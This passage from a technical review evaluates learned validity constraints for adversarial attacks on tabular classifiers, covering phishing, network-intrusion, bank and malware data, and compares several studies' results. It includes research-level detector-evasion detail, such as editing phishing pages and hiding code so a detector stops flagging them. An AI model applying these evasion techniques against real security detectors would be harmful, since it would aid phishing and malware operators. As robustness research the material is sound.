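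The clause counts give a rough idea of how many learned rules are false. The algorithm learned 5,874 clauses from the network training data alone, but 5,330 from the full dataset. If both runs used the same bins for continuous features, the test records contradicted 544 clauses, or about 9%. These clauses had little effect on ordinary records, since only 1.7% of the test records broke any clause. False clauses may affect an attack more, because it searches for unusual records.

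### Soft denial constraints

A single malformed record is enough to delete a true clause from Valiant's set. To avoid this, Ben-Tov and colleagues used FastADC, a database algorithm that mines soft denial constraints, which a small share of the data may break. They allowed up to 1% for each constraint.

To choose which constraints to keep, they ranked 10,000 of the shortest constraints by brevity, support in the data and how few violations they had. They set the weights for these criteria by inspecting the results.

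Small errors add up over thousands of rules. If each of 5,000 formulas independently rejected one genuine record in 40,000, about 12% of genuine records would fail at least one formula. The 5,000 formulas that Ben-Tov and colleagues chose for the bank data rejected 11.7% of genuine test records.

### Null-space relations

Nishad and colleagues learn linear equations by putting the normal training records into a matrix X, one record per row, and looking for a non-zero vector c for which X·c is close to zero. The vectors for which X·c is exactly zero form the null space of X. If each record stores a borrower's numbers of open, closed and total accounts, c = (1, 1, −1) is such a vector, because open + closed − total = 0 for every borrower.

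When several equations hold, Nishad and colleagues suggest summing the basis vectors of the null space into one vector, which loses information. Suppose that mortgage + card debt − total debt = 0 also holds. A record with one account too many on the left of one equation and one dollar too few on the left of the other would still satisfy the summed equation, because the errors cancel. Keeping each equation as a separate constraint would avoid this.

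They tested their vectors by comparing normal and anomalous records. At the SWaT water plant, the average product x·c was 0.0098 for normal test readings and 0.1687 for anomalous ones. On the LCLD loans, it was 0.0033 for both groups, as expected, because the same arithmetic applies to good and bad loans.

The result from the water plant shows that the equation is informative but is not a validity constraint in the usual sense. The equation describes normal operation, and the anomalous readings fit it poorly even though they are real records, taken during attacks that researchers staged on a working test plant. The equation still makes sense as part of Ω if the plant uses it as a second alarm, which is how Nishad and colleagues motivate it, but "valid" then means "does not set off the second alarm".

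### Estimating soundness by breaking known rules

Completeness is easy to estimate by counting the genuine test records that satisfy Ω. Soundness is harder to estimate because datasets contain no impossible records, so Ben-Tov and colleagues create them. They take a test record that satisfies the learned constraints, pick one golden constraint, and give a feature a random value that violates that constraint. They repeat this for all pairs of record and golden constraint, and estimate soundness as the share of the resulting invalid records that the learned constraints reject.

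They applied the test to 1,500 bank records.

| Constraint set | Formulas | Completeness | Estimated soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm, one value per feature | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| 100 denial constraints | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 denial constraints | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 7,000 denial constraints, 500 training records each | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100.0% |

A hundred denial constraints did about as well as 51,000 Boolean clauses. Adding more denial constraints caught more invalid records but also rejected more genuine ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the set of 5,000 constraints because it had the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of completeness and soundness. That is a reasonable default, but completeness matters more for proving a model safe, and soundness matters more for demonstrating a real threat.

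The estimate probably overstates how well the constraints catch invalid loans, because random values tend to break a rule by a wide margin. Suppose a learned set requires instalments between 330 and 350 dollars for loans of 10,000 to 11,000. If the test replaces the instalment with a random value between 0 and 1,500, the set rejects about 98.7% of the broken loans. But an attacker who lowers the instalment from 348.75 to 332.14 stays within the permitted range, so the set accepts the change. Drawing the broken values from within the attack's budget would give a more relevant estimate.

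The test also covers only rules that someone already knows. Ben-Tov and colleagues had to write five golden constraints themselves for their phishing data, and a learned set loses no points for missing a rule that nobody thought of. It does lose points under the doubtful golden constraints about students and administrators, for instance by accepting a 36-year-old student.

### When Ω rejects the original record

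A real record always satisfies a complete Ω, so δ = 0 is always feasible. Learned constraints can reject a real record, which makes δ = 0 infeasible. The sets that Ben-Tov and colleagues chose reject 4.6% of the real records in their phishing data, 11.7% in their bank data and 15.3% in their income data. For these records the attack must first repair its starting point, and there may be no valid record within the budget.

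A failed attack on such a record is not evidence about the classifier, so evaluators should at least report these records separately. They could also drop every formula that the original record breaks, because a real record that breaks a formula proves the formula false, unless the record contains an error.

Sheatsley and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2021 attacks by learning clauses from the full dataset, including the records they later attacked. This makes every starting point valid, but new records in a deployed system could violate the learned clauses.

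### Do constraints make models robust?

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues concluded in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust. A year later, Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constraints do make a domain robust. The two studies share several researchers and one dataset, but they use different constraints and attacks and make different comparisons.

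The 2020 study used two network datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, and two image datasets, of handwritten digits and traffic signs. Its rules for NSL-KDD depend on the protocol. They allow a feature with TCP, for example, if the two appear together in at least one training record. The attack changes the most influential feature, switches the protocol if the new value requires it, and sets features that the new protocol forbids to zero. On both network and image data, it made the models classify more than 95% of the attacked inputs as the target class. Against one NSL-KDD model, it changed about four of the 123 columns on average.

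This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the constraints, because network data and photographs differ in many other ways. Sheatsley and colleagues found the network models surprisingly fragile, partly because some feature values occur almost only in benign traffic. A fragile model can be as easy to attack under constraints as a more robust model is without them. The constraints were also loose, since none of them related one count to another arithmetically.

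The 2021 study compared attacks on the same data before and after enforcing constraints, which is a better design. It used NSL-KDD reduced to 11 features and a phishing dataset reduced to 10. PGD ran without the learned clauses, and a solver then tried to repair its results by changing at most 20% of the features. Up to 82% of the PGD examples broke a clause, and enforcing the clauses raised accuracy on the phishing data by up to 34%.

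However, the study counted every example that the solver could not repair as correctly classified. On the phishing data this applied to about 40% of the PGD examples, which could account for the whole rise. The study's other attack, which changes one feature at a time, produced few invalid examples, and the solver could repair nearly all of them. So the reported gain in robustness may mainly reflect how badly PGD suits such data. Sheatsley and colleagues had also tried enforcing the clauses at every step, but this sometimes confined the attack to small regions around the input.

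Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by learning the same kind of clauses from the same phishing data and running several attacks on their own network. Their version of the 2021 PGD attack produced valid, mislabelled records for 32.4% of the inputs, and a tuned PGD did so for 67.1%. TabPGD with feature freezing and Z3 reached the 87.6% mentioned earlier, compared with 60.0% for the best attacks of 2021. The choice of attack alone therefore changed the success rate by 55 points.

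Some differences from 2021 remain, because Ben-Tov and colleagues formed the bins differently and let the solver change up to half of the features. But their attack reached 77.7% even without access to the clauses, which shows that most of its success did not depend on the solver and that these clauses are easy to satisfy.

Stricter constraints made the attack harder. With denial constraints instead of the Boolean clauses, its success rate on the phishing data was only 58.5%. On the bank data, it fell from about 78% to about 30% as the F1 score of the denial constraints rose from 13% to 80%. True rules probably caused part of this fall, but false rules and attacks that the solver missed must have contributed too, and the experiment does not separate the three causes.

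These results are consistent if we distinguish the attack's success rate from the model's exact robustness. Adding constraints can never lower exact robust accuracy, so the 2021 study's claim is right in that sense. How much constraints raise it depends on which real attacks they rule out, and none of the three studies measured that. Under loose constraints, suitable attacks succeeded often in the 2020 and 2024 studies, while an unsuitable one succeeded rarely in the 2021 study. A better test would keep the model and the records fixed, add true constraints one at a time, and use the strongest available attack at each stage.

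### From a valid vector to a real object

A record can satisfy every formula in Ω and still be impractical or suspicious. The 2025 review separates feasibility (which covers immutable features, value types and relations between features) from plausibility. For instance, a slightly higher income may break no rule, but an expert may notice that it doesn't fit the applicant's job or expenses.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether altered vectors correspond to real objects by trying to build those objects. They collected 11 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, computed their features, and attacked the resulting vectors. They then edited each page and its address by hand to match the altered vector. In the best case, this worked for six of the 11 pages.

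One recipe required an address of 113 characters instead of 112, with 14 digits instead of 15, and a function that sends form data by e-mail. The researchers adjusted the address and put the e-mail function in a part of the script that never runs. The page looked and worked as before, but the detector no longer flagged it. This worked because the feature only records whether the function appears in the code. Whether a vector is valid therefore depends on how the program computes the features as well as on what web pages are like.

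The mined denial constraints did not help in this test. The attack did as well when it only kept the number of changed features small. The constraints captured coarse rules, such as an address having no more digits than characters, but missed the finer relations between the shares of different kinds of links. With 11 pages, the test could detect only a large benefit, but it suggests that a record with few changes is more likely to be real than one that merely satisfies an imperfect Ω.

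Network attacks are harder to check this way, because someone has to replay the traffic and see whether it still does harm. In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues argued that this is impractical for old datasets, whose networks no longer exist. They instead tested how many features an attacker needs to be able to change. For each of 55,723 combinations of features, they barred the attack from changing those features and ran it on 317 NSL-KDD records. The success rate began to fall when only about 12 of the 41 features could be changed, and with five it was still just under 50%. So if an attack's harmful behaviour depends on a moderate number of features, evasion may still be possible without changing them. This argument is indirect, however, because the features that matter to the attacker are not a random selection.

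The 2022 study by Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether training a model on unrealistic examples protects it against realistic ones, which can take thousands of times longer to produce. For botnet traffic, the realistic attack was FENCE, which respects the constraints on network features. For text, it was TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, while the unrealistic attack introduced spelling errors. For malware, it was AIMED, which alters actual Windows programs and runs them to check that they still work. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack.

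| Data | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% (PGD) | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% (spelling errors) | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% (spelling errors) | 43.2% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% (PGD) | 95.2% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 75.8% (MoEvA2 with constraints) | 95.2% |

None of the PGD examples for botnet traffic satisfied the constraints, yet training on them protected the model completely against FENCE. Both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. However, the result shows only that the trained model resists FENCE. A search attack might still succeed, as MoEvA2 did on botnet models that gradient attacks could not break.

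The malware results give the clearest reason to be cautious about Ω. Every MoEvA2 example satisfied the constraints, which came from the file format and from patterns in existing files, but training on these examples gave no protection against AIMED, even with four times as many of them. MoEvA2 had mostly changed the byte frequencies, while AIMED also changed many features that describe which system functions a program imports. AIMED can make only the alterations its designers gave it, so its programs do not cover everything a real attacker could do either. But they are real programs, and the constraints had not led MoEvA2's search to the changes they contain.
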